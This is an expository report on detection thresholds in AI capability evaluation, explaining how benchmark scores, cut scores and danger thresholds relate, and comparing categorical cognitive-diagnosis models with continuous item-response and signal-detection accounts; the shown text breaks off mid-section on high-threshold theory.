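# Detection Thresholds in AI Capability Evaluation

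## When a difference in benchmark scores changes what a system is seen to do

Capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers test their models before release, public institutes test some of them again, and someone then has to judge from the results whether, for example, a model can break into a protected computer. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks the system solved.

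A test's detection threshold is the level of ability a system needs before the test reliably shows a given behaviour. Improvement that stays below the threshold, or starts above it, does not change whether the test shows the behaviour. So when evaluators want a yes or no answer, a small difference in benchmark scores can change the result if it crosses the threshold, while a larger difference elsewhere may not.

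### Scores, abilities and behaviour

A score is the number a test produces. A latent ability is the unobserved level of skill that evaluators take the score to reflect. Observed behaviour is what the system did, such as finding or missing a flaw in a program. People regularly confuse the three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability to reason mathematically.

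*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to explain why a benchmark score is not yet a measurement of ability. People trust the height of the mercury as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat, and nobody understands benchmarks that well. If one model gets 86% on a broad examination and another gets 84%, the first does not necessarily have more of any ability, since the two-point difference may be noise and the questions may draw on several different skills. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes the same distinction in terms from metrology, the science of measurement, calling the raw score an "instrument indication" and the capability inferred from it a "measurement outcome".

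The score also depends on which tasks the designers included. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of a system that scored 79.8% on one mathematical benchmark, which is a poor guide to its scores even on other mathematical benchmarks. One remedy is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate a test taker's ability while accounting for the difficulty of each question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models, so that a correct answer to a hard question affects the estimate differently from a correct answer to an easy one.

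Even a well-made test distinguishes levels of ability only within a limited range. If every task is too hard, a weak system and a very weak one both score zero, which is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when every task is so easy that good and excellent systems both score 100%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that a score of zero therefore seldom means complete incapability, nor a full score complete mastery. The floor can also be above zero, since blind guessing on questions with five options scores 20% on average. The usable range is wider for some tests than for others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, plots the expected score on each benchmark against a model's level on the index. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises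 the score a lot, and models soon reach the ceiling. Benchmarks with shallower curves separate models over a wider range of capability.

### The central claim

Suppose that a test shows a behaviour when a system's ability is at or above a threshold T, and otherwise does not. Take two systems with abilities a and b, where a is the lower. The difference between them changes what an evaluator observes only if

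a < T ≤ b.

A difference in benchmark scores changes what a system is seen to do only when the lower score, a, is below the detection threshold and the higher score, b, is at or above it. This condition does not depend on the size of the gap, b − a.

If four systems have abilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a test has a threshold of 25, the systems at 10 and 20 will not show the behaviour and the systems at 30 and 40 will. Only the step from 20 to 30 makes a visible difference, even though all three steps are equal. If the same systems take a harder test with a threshold of 35, the system at 30 will no longer show the behaviour, and only the step from 30 to 40 will make a visible difference.

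A small gap between scores can change what a system is seen to do when a larger one does not, because the gap has to span the detection threshold. On the first test, a step from 24 to 26 changes the observation, but a step from 10 to 24 does not, though it is seven times as large. Once the threshold is known, only the gap's position matters. For someone who doesn't know where the threshold is, size still matters because a larger gap is more likely to span it. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 50, a gap of 10 within that range has a one in five chance of spanning it, and a gap of 20 has a two in five chance.

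The example draws a sharp line between systems that succeed reliably and those that don't, but a real evaluation needs a rule for what counts as "reliably", and different rules put the line in different places. Suppose that a system succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt. It passes about 97% of the time if the rule requires at least one success in five attempts, and about 3% of the time if all five must succeed. Faghih, Cheng and Saha (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, studied a choice of this kind by putting questions in five equivalent wordings, across six benchmarks and more than twenty models. For about half of the pairs of models with nearly equal averages, which model looked better depended on whether one success in five was enough or all five were required. Two systems with the same average can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

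The example also ranks all four systems on a single scale, which is not always possible with real systems. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems sorted into tiers. As of December 2025, one model appeared to solve roughly 40% of the ordinary tiers and 20% of the hardest, and the other about 60% and 5%, so it is not obvious which has more mathematical ability. The central claim holds for each skill on which the systems can be ranked, and an evaluator who uses it must specify the skill.

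### Gaps and margins of error

The word "interval" can mean either the distance between two systems' scores, which this report calls a score gap, or the range of values for one system that is compatible with its test results. The second is an uncertainty interval, as when an estimate comes with "plus or minus 4".

Two systems differ in what they are seen to do when a threshold falls between their scores. When the threshold instead falls inside the uncertainty interval around one system's score, nobody yet knows which side that system is on. With the threshold at 25, an estimate of 23 plus or minus 4 runs from 19 to 27, so the system could be on either side. An estimate of 15 plus or minus 4 is just as imprecise, but its whole range, 11 to 19, is below the threshold.

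More testing helps only in the first case. *Classification and Measurement*, a note on pass-fail examinations, describes a region of uncertainty that extends two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error) on either side of the pass mark and narrows as the examiner adds questions. It narrows slowly, because the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparable questions. If the estimate is 23, the evaluator needs about four times as many questions to cut the margin from 4 to 2, at which point the interval just reaches the threshold. If the estimate is 24.5, the margin has to fall to 0.5, which takes about sixty-four times as many. An evaluator whose estimate was 15 could have stopped earlier.

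When two systems are compared, either estimate could be on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, two systems might have estimated scores of 23 and 27 against a threshold of 25, each with a margin of error of 4 (two standard errors). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nothing else is known about the systems, each has about an 84% chance of being on the side where its estimate puts it, so the chance that both are is about 71%.

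### Detection threshold, danger threshold and cut score

So far, "the threshold" has meant the detection threshold, a level of ability relative to one test. Two other cutoffs are easy to mistake for it.

The danger threshold is the level of latent ability at which the possible harm changes enough to call for different safeguards. It depends on what people could do with the system, not on any test. The cut score is the test result, expressed as a number of tasks or a percentage, at or above which evaluators declare the capability present. Evaluators choose the cut score, and it is a point on the scale of results rather than ability.

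Suppose the test with the detection threshold of 25 has 40 tasks, the evaluators have set a cut score of 30 tasks, and the danger threshold happens to be 15.

| Ability of the system | Tasks solved, of 40 | Does the test show the behaviour? (detection threshold 25) | Do evaluators declare it present? (cut score 30 tasks) | Does the harm call for different safeguards? (danger threshold 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
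| 10 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 20 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| 30 | 28 | yes | no | yes |
| 40 | 38 | yes | yes | yes |

The system at 20 is the worrying one because it has passed the danger threshold but scores zero, the test's floor, just like the harmless system at 10. The system at 30 performs the behaviour 28 times during the evaluation, but the evaluators still report no problem because the cut score is 30. They can easily correct that mistake by lowering the cut score, but no cut score can separate the systems at 10 and 20, since their results are the same. Only an easier or more sensitive test could tell them apart.

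If the danger threshold is 35 instead and nothing else changes, the cut score of 30 tasks, which looked careless under the earlier threshold, sorts all four systems correctly. The test begins to show the behaviour at 25, below the danger threshold, and an evaluator could use the difference as a warning. An evaluator cannot tell from the test alone whether a cut score is too strict or too lax.

Whether a system reaches a cut score also depends partly on chance. If the system at 30 has an independent 70% chance of succeeding at each of 40 tasks, it will average 28 successes but reach 30 or more in about three runs out of ten. Rudner (2001) makes the general point about examinations in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, explaining that unless a test is perfectly reliable, some people whose true ability is above the cut score will fail and some whose ability is below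 it will pass.

Medical laboratories already distinguish between a cut-off for test results and the smallest amount a test can detect. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports both for an assay that measures a tuberculosis antigen in sputum. The "limit of blank" is the highest result that a sample with none of the substance is likely to give. It applies to the instrument's readings, as a cut score does, and was set at the mean of 120 blank readings plus 1.645 standard deviations. The "limit of detection" is the lowest concentration that the assay can consistently detect, so it applies to the true amount, as a detection threshold does. Neither limit determines the concentration at which a doctor should change the treatment.

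### What kind of number an ability is

The four systems had abilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and such numbers need a justification. The standard classification of measurement scales, from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorts them by how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, they give only an order, as with the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale adds a true zero. In Perrier's examples from AI, a model's architecture type is nominal, its leaderboard position is ordinal, and an ability estimate from item response theory would be on an interval scale, though Perrier marks this last example as hypothetical.

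Stevens's quick check is to square all of a scale's values. If the scale still serves its purpose, it was not an interval scale. Squaring the abilities in the example gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, with the threshold at 625. The gaps are no longer equal, but the step from the second system to the third is still the only one that crosses the threshold. The estimate of 23 plus or minus 4 now runs from 361 to 729, so it still doesn't show which side of the threshold the system is on. The central claim therefore needs only an ordinal scale. Saying that the three gaps are equal, or that two estimates are equally imprecise, requires an interval scale, and it is much less clear that any measure of AI capability provides one.

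This suits benchmarks rather well. Lizka holds that most benchmark scores can loosely rank models and track milestones of the form "can a model do X yet?", but cannot support conclusions about how large an advance was. A threshold question is a milestone question. Conversely, Lewis notes, crediting the psychologist Joel Michell, that tests that report only which side of a sharp line a system falls on can never yield more than an order. If the four systems take both tests, with thresholds at 25 and 35, they fall into three groups, with 10 and 20 together at the bottom. The results don't show how far apart the groups are.

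### Where the threshold lies

The example set a threshold of 25, but people who work on evaluation disagree about what such a number describes. Some think it describes the system, which either has a capability or lacks it, as the mastery models of educational testing assume. Others think it describes the test. On their view, ability is continuous and the chance of success rises with it along a response curve, so the threshold comes from the choice of tasks and marking rule. A third view is that it describes the decision the test serves, because the size of a gap between scores has no fixed meaning until somebody has to act differently above a threshold than below it.

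## The view that a capability is either present or absent

People who think that a detection threshold describes the system itself hold that a capability is either present or absent. For example, a child who has never learned to borrow in subtraction gets both 52 − 17 and 83 − 48 wrong. Once she learns the method, she gets both right, apart from the occasional careless mistake, and it would be odd to say that she used to have 30% of the ability to borrow. For a skill of this kind, a scale that places systems at 10, 20, 30 and 40 makes distinctions that don't exist, and an evaluator only needs to find out whether a system has the skill.

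### From Guttman's scales to skill profiles

The social scientist Louis Guttman gave the idea a simple statistical form in the 1940s. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one. Four items allow sixteen patterns of right and wrong answers, but only five fit a perfect scale, so the total score is enough to tell exactly which items a person passed. The scale does not account for luck or carelessness, and real answers rarely fit it.

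The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld allowed for error in latent class analysis, which he published in 1950. He assumed that people belong to classes that nobody can observe directly, and that each class has its own probability of a given answer to each item. Within a class, a person's answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to another. Cognitive diagnosis models, which educational researchers have developed since the 1980s, also describe each class as a list of skills its members have or lack.

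The same mathematics has uses outside education. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (Gu and Xu, 2018) gives the example of epidemiologists who use imperfect laboratory tests to look for the pathogens behind a disease. Each pathogen is either present or absent, so mixed results are put down to errors in the tests rather than to a partial infection. The categorical view treats mixed test scores in the same way.

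### How the DINA model works

A popular cognitive diagnosis model is DINA ("deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"), which Brian Junker and Klaas Sijtsma described in 2001. It starts with a skill vector, a list of ones and zeros that records which skills a system has. Suppose breaking into a computer takes three skills: reading code, spotting a flaw in it, and writing a program that exploits the flaw. A system with only the first two has the vector (1, 1, 0).

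The Q-matrix is a table that records which skills each item requires, with a row for each item and a column for each skill. An item whose answer is the flaw has the row (1, 1, 0), and an item whose answer is a working attack has the row (1, 1, 1). Under the AND rule, a system is capable of an item only if it has every skill in the item's row.

The last step adds errors. A capable system still fails with a slip probability s, and an incapable one still succeeds with a guess probability g:

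P(correct) = 1 − s if the system has every required skill, and g if it lacks any of them.

The system with two of the three skills therefore does no better on the attack item than a system with none. When it acquires the third, its chance of success jumps from g to 1 − s. A system could gain skills one by one without any change in its results on the hardest items, so the categorical view can easily explain reports of sudden abilities in larger models. A related model, DINO, uses an OR rule, so any one of the skills is enough. It suits tasks that can be done in several ways, where the behaviour appears with the first skill instead of the last.

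### Five items and one skill

Suppose five items all need the same single skill, with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the system has the skill. A correct answer is 4.5 times as likely from a system with the skill as from one without it (0.9 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4.5. A wrong answer divides them by 8 (0.1 against 0.8). Three correct answers and two wrong ones give odds of 4.5³ ÷ 8², or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.59.

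| Correct answers, of 5 | Probability of mastery, guess 0.2 | Probability of mastery, guess 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.95 |

With a guess probability of 0.2, mastery is very unlikely after zero or two correct answers but nearly certain after four. This uneven change is expected on the categorical view, because the number of correct answers is only evidence about which of two states the system is in.

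The cut score can change even when the system's state does not. If the items are true-or-false questions, with a guess probability of 0.5, mastery becomes more likely than not at four correct answers instead of three. The cut score also depends on the evaluator's starting assumption. With a guess probability of 0.2 but a prior probability of mastery of only 0.1, the probability of mastery is 0.14 after three correct answers and 0.85 after four. Someone who thinks the threshold is in the system can accept this, because these changes affect only the evidence needed to reach a verdict.

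Categorical models also have a practical appeal. On a continuous scale, an evaluator may need many times more questions to place a system that is close to the threshold. If there are only two states, no system can be close to the threshold. In the example, if half of the systems have the skill, an evaluator who declares mastery whenever it is more likely than not will be wrong about 3.3% of the time with five items and 0.4% of the time with ten.

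### Skill profiles of language models

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They had no list of the skills each problem required, so they used software to group the problems by the content of their text and solutions. The 28 groups, with names such as "Vector Operations", served as a first draft of the Q-matrix, which the fitting procedure then revised using the models' answers.

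The profiles contain information that a total score does not. Models built on DeepSeek had an average mastery probability of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations, while models built on Qwen were fairly even across the 28 skills. This is a good reason to measure skills separately, but a weaker reason to think that each skill is binary, since continuous scales, one for each skill, could show the same unevenness.

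The estimated error rates fit the categorical view less well. The average guess probability was 0.15, but a language model with every skill a problem required solved it only about half the time. Liu and colleagues call their average of 0.53 a "slipping" parameter, though their formulas define the symbol as the probability of success given mastery; the success rate is roughly half under either reading. In the five-item example, with a slip probability of 0.47 and a guess probability of 0.15, two correct answers would be enough to make mastery more likely than not, and a system that failed all five would still have about a 5% chance of having the skill.

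A slip is supposed to be a lapse by somebody who knows how to do the task. In these results, slip probabilities closely followed problem difficulty, with a correlation of −0.88 between an item's slip parameter and the share of models that solved it. DINA has no separate difficulty parameter, so when masters of "Solve Equations" fail the harder equations, it counts the failures as slips. A simpler explanation is that these models can solve some equations and not others.

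The evidence on fit doesn't settle whether skills are binary or continuous. Language models' average mastery across the skills had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their plain accuracy, which is reassuring but would also be expected if ability were continuous. Liu and colleagues also tested their procedure on simulated data. In one of the settings closest to the real data, with 30 skills, 1,000 items and 3,000 respondents, it classified about 98% of individual skills correctly and got the whole profile right for about 61% of respondents. But the simulated respondents were designed to have binary skills, and the paper's main text does not compare how well DINA and a continuous model fit the MATH answers.

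Two further choices limit what the results can show about thresholds. Before the analysis, the researchers removed every model and every problem with an average below 5%, which left out the models closest to the test's floor. The revised Q-matrix also contains some requirements that the researchers themselves call noise, such as "Game Theory with Integers" for a problem that asks for the sum of the odd numbers between 500 and 700. Under the AND rule, a model that lacks one of these unneeded skills counts as unable to solve the problem.

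In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) compared four theories of capability. They gave seven small open models eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme, recommending a film and recognising sarcasm. They analysed the answers using average scores, item response theory, a cognitive diagnosis model with the AND rule, and a network in which some skills depend on others.

The AI models did badly at recommending films, and the cognitive diagnosis model could account for this only by lowering its estimate of their social reasoning. The network included world knowledge as an additional skill, which could explain some of the poor performance, and it gave much higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. A finding that a skill is absent can therefore depend on which other skills the evaluator included.

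For this experiment, however, Jo and Wilson dropped the assumption that skills are binary and let each one take any real value. Their method keeps the Q-matrix, the part of cognitive diagnosis that says which tasks need which skills, but a system's level of a skill can now rise gradually, with no point at which the skill changes from absent to present. The experiment shows that skill profiles are useful without binary skills. It doesn't show that skills are continuous, because Jo and Wilson wanted to illustrate how much the choice of theory matters and did not test which theory is right.

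Jo and Wilson's more general objection applies to every model in this family. The calculation for the five items multiplied the odds once for each answer, which is valid only if slips and guesses are independent. They argue that AI systems make systematic errors, because a change of wording or format can affect many answers at once. In the extreme case, a system with the skill misreads the format shared by all five items and fails every one. The five failures then provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of mastery after a score of zero is 0.11 instead of 0.00003.

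### Why a network's skills might be discrete

None of this explains why a neural network, whose parameters change by small amounts during training, would have skills that are either on or off. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a reason in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suggested that the average prediction error of language models, which was already known to fall smoothly as the models grow, roughly along a power law, is the sum of many small steps. They hypothesized that a network learns discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful ones.

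The power law then follows from how often each unit is needed, if the k-th most common unit is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first n units still makes the errors that the remaining units would prevent, and the total frequency of these errors falls roughly as n^−α. Michaud and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial problem made up of many subtasks, some much more common than others. Their networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average error declined smoothly.

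The evidence from real language models was more mixed. Some individual predictions improved abruptly with size and others gradually. To explain the gradual ones, the researchers supposed that they draw on several units. In a 2024 analysis of the same artificial problem, Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues modelled the learning of each skill as an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply but passes through intermediate levels. In 2025, Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark found that a network's skills often aren't confined to separate sets of components that could be removed. A skill spread across the network could still be all or nothing in its effects, but the idea of separate units is now less natural.

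The hypothesis also concerns units much smaller than the capabilities evaluators worry about. Continuing a numbered list might be one unit, while breaking into a computer would need a great many. If the task needs all of them, the AND rule applies and the capability appears when the last unit does. If each unit slightly improves the chance of success, the capability grows gradually even though every unit is discrete.

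### When mastery comes in degrees

Educational statisticians have tried to measure how often skills are binary. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Shang, Erosheva and Xu, 2021) gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for each skill. Binary mastery is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. Someone with a score of 0.5 acts like a master on about half the items and like a non-master on the rest.

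On the five-item test, with the original slip and guess probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, such a half-master has a 55% chance of answering each item correctly (halfway between 90% and 20%). An evaluator who assumes binary mastery and requires at least three correct answers will declare the skill present about 59% of the time. Adding items makes the error worse. If the half-master answers 55 of 100 items correctly, the binary calculation puts the probability of mastery at about 0.00002, so the evaluator becomes almost certain that the skill is absent even though the system answered more than half the items correctly.

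Shang and colleagues looked at two sets of real answers. In the first, 536 middle school students solved 20 fraction-subtraction problems that drew on eight skills. Mastery of five of the skills, including finding a common denominator, looked close to binary, with most students near 0 or 1. Mastery of the other three looked partial. The second set came from 2,922 people who took the grammar section of an English examination, where mastery of all three skills varied by degree. The partial-mastery models fitted both sets better overall.

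The pattern makes sense because finding a common denominator is a procedure that one learns, like borrowing in subtraction, whereas command of English grammar accumulates over years. It suggests that some capabilities are binary and others are not, and that evidence is needed to tell which. Evaluators can check by fitting the partial-mastery model, which does little harm when mastery is binary because its estimated scores are then mostly near 0 and 1.

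The binary model can also be a tolerable simplification. Shang and colleagues simulated people with partial mastery of three unrelated skills. The binary model's average error in the items' success probabilities was about 0.15, compared with about 0.05 for the partial-mastery model. But on the coarser task of classifying each person as above or below the halfway mark, the binary model was wrong 29% of the time and the partial-mastery model 28%. The difference was larger in other settings.

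### Whether the answers can reveal the skills

Even if skills are binary, a test may be unable to show who has which. Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two different sets of parameters predict exactly the same pattern of answers. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that DINA is identifiable exactly when its Q-matrix meets three conditions:

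- Every skill has at least one item that requires it and nothing else.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills are required by exactly the same remaining items.

The five-item test of one skill meets the conditions. Gu and Xu give a ten-item, two-skill example that fails. One item needs only the first skill, one needs only the second, and the other eight need both, which breaks the third condition. They simulated 100,000 respondents and found two sets of parameters that fitted the answers equally well. The guess probabilities of the two single-skill items were about 0.20 each in one set, and 0.32 and 0.05 in the other. The sets also differed slightly in how many respondents had each skill. More respondents would not have helped, because the fault was in the choice of items.

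Real tests often fail to meet these conditions. In the fractions test, only two of the eight skills have an item that tests that skill alone. Liu and colleagues' draft Q-matrix, however, meets all three conditions, since it assigns each problem to a single skill and gives every skill at least ten problems. Gu and Xu also found weaker conditions under which a test still determines some of the parameters.

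The first condition matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator might use only complete attacks, because those are what people fear, and each attack needs all three skills from the earlier example. Such a test can separate systems that have all three skills from the rest, but however many attacks it includes, it can't separate a system that lacks one skill from a system that lacks all three, because under the AND rule both succeed only by guessing. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs items that test each skill separately.

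These theorems assume that skills are binary. Gu and Xu state that their conditions depend only on the Q-matrix "under correct model specification", which requires both that the skills really are binary and that the Q-matrix is correct. A test can meet all the conditions and still give a wrong result with high confidence for a test-taker who has partly mastered a skill.

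## The view that ability is continuous and the test creates the threshold

Categorical models do not easily describe a system that has partly mastered a skill, which continuous models treat as the normal case. On the continuous view, no particular level of ability marks the point where a capability appears, so whether a system counts as having the capability depends on the test.

For example, Epoch AI places one version of GPT-5 mini, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 142 on its index of general capability. The model scored 78% on a mock American mathematics competition for school students and 19% on FrontierMath. An evaluator who used only the first test would say the model could do difficult mathematics, while one who used only the second would probably say it couldn't.

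### The response curve

The usual response curve is logistic, which means that it is S-shaped, starting near 0 and levelling off near 1:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope determines how quickly that chance changes as ability moves above or below difficulty. If a task has a difficulty of 25 and a slope of 1, systems with abilities of 23, 25 and 27 succeed 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a slope of 4, the system with an ability of 23 almost never succeeds and the one with an ability of 27 almost always does.

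Truong and Koyejo call this the two-parameter model because each task has its own difficulty and slope. A simpler version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives every task the same slope. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses.

The clearest argument that thresholds come from tests uses the Rasch model. With a slope of 1, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task, whatever its difficulty. But the same one-unit gap is much easier to detect on some tasks than on others. On a task with a difficulty of 25.5, systems with abilities of 25 and 26 succeed 38% and 62% of the time. On a task with a difficulty of 30, they succeed 0.7% and 1.8% of the time, and an evaluator would typically need well over a thousand attempts by each system to tell them apart.

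The curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the detection threshold is a zone rather than a point. To find the zone's width, rearrange the formula to give the ability needed for any chance of success P:

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(P / (1 − P))

At a 95% chance of success, the odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so a system needs an ability of b + 2.94/a. By symmetry, a system with a 5% chance has an ability of b − 2.94/a. The distance between these two abilities is about 5.9/a, so the zone is about 5.9 units wide for a slope of 1 and about 1.5 units wide for a slope of 4.

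The choice of 5% and 95% is a convention. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 20% and 80% to compare two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on its index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would take slightly less than a year to make that gain on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML, where it would be hard to pick a date on which the capability appeared.

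Which of the two benchmarks has the lower threshold also depends on the rule. On WeirdML, a model reaches 20%, the first signs of success, at about 128 on the index, compared with about 139 on ARC-AGI. But it reaches 80%, or reliable success, first on ARC-AGI, at about 152, compared with about 163 on WeirdML.

The width of a zone means little without such a comparison, because the units are arbitrary. The index builds on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) that puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues point out that multiplying every ability and difficulty by the same number, and dividing every slope by it, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

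### An all-or-nothing threshold as a very steep curve

The zone shrinks as the slope increases, and is only 0.06 units wide at a slope of 100. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that the curve converges to a step function as the slope goes to infinity. At that limit, a system always succeeds if its ability is above the task's difficulty and always fails if it is below.

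If the curve also has a floor at the guess probability and a ceiling at one minus the slip probability, its limit as the slope goes to infinity is the DINA formula for a task that needs one skill. Someone who believes ability is continuous can therefore accept that some tasks have sharp thresholds, and treat them as tasks with very steep curves. The evaluator can then estimate the slope instead of assuming it is infinite.

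Estimating the slope requires systems near the threshold. If a task has a difficulty of 25 and the closest systems have abilities of 24 and 26, a slope of 10 means that the first will fail and the second will succeed, each more than 99.99% of the time. A slope of 1,000 would give practically the same results, so the evaluator can't tell whether the change is gradual or abrupt. If developers release models in large jumps, a curve can look like a step just because no model had an ability close enough to the threshold.

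The logistic curve also assumes that more of the quality being measured never makes success less likely. This is reasonable for an ability but often wrong for a propensity (a tendency to behave in a certain way). Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but a reckless system might choose the third and a very cautious one the first. On their scale of risk aversion, the chance of the right answer is about 50% at −3 and at 1, and higher in between. Systems at −4 and 2 would both usually get it wrong, even though both 50% thresholds lie between them. The rule that a gap changes the observation when it spans a threshold therefore applies to abilities, which have only one threshold.

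### A benchmark as a sensor

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to a sensor that works well only within a certain range. A model's score varies somewhat around the value that its ability predicts. To find out how much uncertainty this noise creates about ability, they divide it by the steepness of the curve at that point:

uncertainty in ability ≈ noise in the score ÷ steepness of the curve at that score

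The slope of a logistic curve at a score of P is a × P × (1 − P), where a is a constant. The slope is 0.25a at 50% but only about 0.05a at 95%, so the same amount of noise in the score leaves about five times as much uncertainty about a model's ability at 95% as at 50%.

*A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using Epoch AI's index and Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A hypothetical model that scored 50% on Tier 4 would have an estimated index score of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, and one that scored 95% would have an estimated 176, plus or minus 4. These figures imply a slope of about 0.2 and noise of about four percentage points. The margins are one standard deviation of the noise, whereas the earlier examples in this report used two standard errors.

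Ihle and Bynke call this a toy model and advise readers to take its curves with "a huge grain of salt". The model assumes equal noise at every score, but they found that scores tend to vary less in the tails of the curve than in the middle, so the margin of 4 is probably too wide. Epoch AI's current method accounts for this by making the noise proportional to the square root of P × (1 − P). With that change, the margin at 95% would fall to about 1.7, which is still more than twice the margin at 50%.

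Some benchmarks also contain faulty questions. Ho and colleagues note that scores may then level off below 100%. A model whose score stopped rising only because of wrong answer keys would look less capable than it was.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If the curve from the toy model still applied, that score would correspond to about 181 on the index. One more percentage point would raise the estimate by more than 3 index points, compared with about 0.2 in the middle of the curve.

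The sensor account also explains how a designer's choices create a threshold. Suppose she can use 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally difficult, the test will detect small differences between systems near that level and almost none elsewhere. If she varies their difficulty, the test will cover a wider range, but its estimates will be noisier because there are fewer questions at each level. A designer who wants to know whether systems have passed a particular danger threshold should put most of her questions near it, provided she knows roughly where it is.

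An evaluator may also misjudge where her test's threshold is. When a benchmark is new and very hard, most models score close to zero, on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. An evaluator who relied on it would expect models to start succeeding at a higher level of ability than they really do. If the test is for a dangerous capability, this is worse than expecting success too early. Epoch AI now includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, but this improves the estimates of models' ability more than the estimates of the hardest benchmarks' difficulty.

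*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* raises the broader objection that estimates from item response theory depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the researchers include. Adding new models can change the estimated difficulty of an old test even though its questions are the same. This weakens the comparison with a physical sensor, whose calibration shouldn't depend on what else people have measured.

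### The same dispute about the senses

Psychologists have had a similar argument about human perception. In 1860, Gustav Fechner described methods for finding the weakest stimulus that a person can detect. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* distinguishes two meanings of "threshold". The empirical threshold is the strength at which an observer reaches a chosen level of performance, such as 75% correct. The theoretical threshold is a strength below which the stimulus has no effect. An experimenter can move the empirical threshold by choosing a different percentage, but the theoretical one would be a fact about the observer.

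High-threshold theory, dominant until the 1950s, held that the theoretical threshold exists. Signal detection theory replaced the threshold with continuous evidence. The psychologist John Swets posed the question in the title of a 1961 *Science* article, *Is There a Sensory Threshold?*, and his 1966 textbook with David Green became the classic account of signal detection theory.

The two theories make different predictions about a simple experiment. An observer listens for a faint tone, which is present on only some trials, and says "yes" or "no" each time. A "yes" is a hit if the tone is present and a false alarm if it is absent. The experimenter then makes the observer more or less willing to say "yes", for example by changing the rewards, and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate.

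According to high-threshold theory, the tone crosses the threshold with some probability p, and the observer then always says "yes". On all other trials, the observer has no information and guesses "yes" at a rate g. When there is no tone, only guesses can produce a "yes", so the false alarm rate is g. The hit rate is then

hit rate = p + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

which is a straight line. Extra willingness to guess adds hits and false alarms in a fixed proportion.

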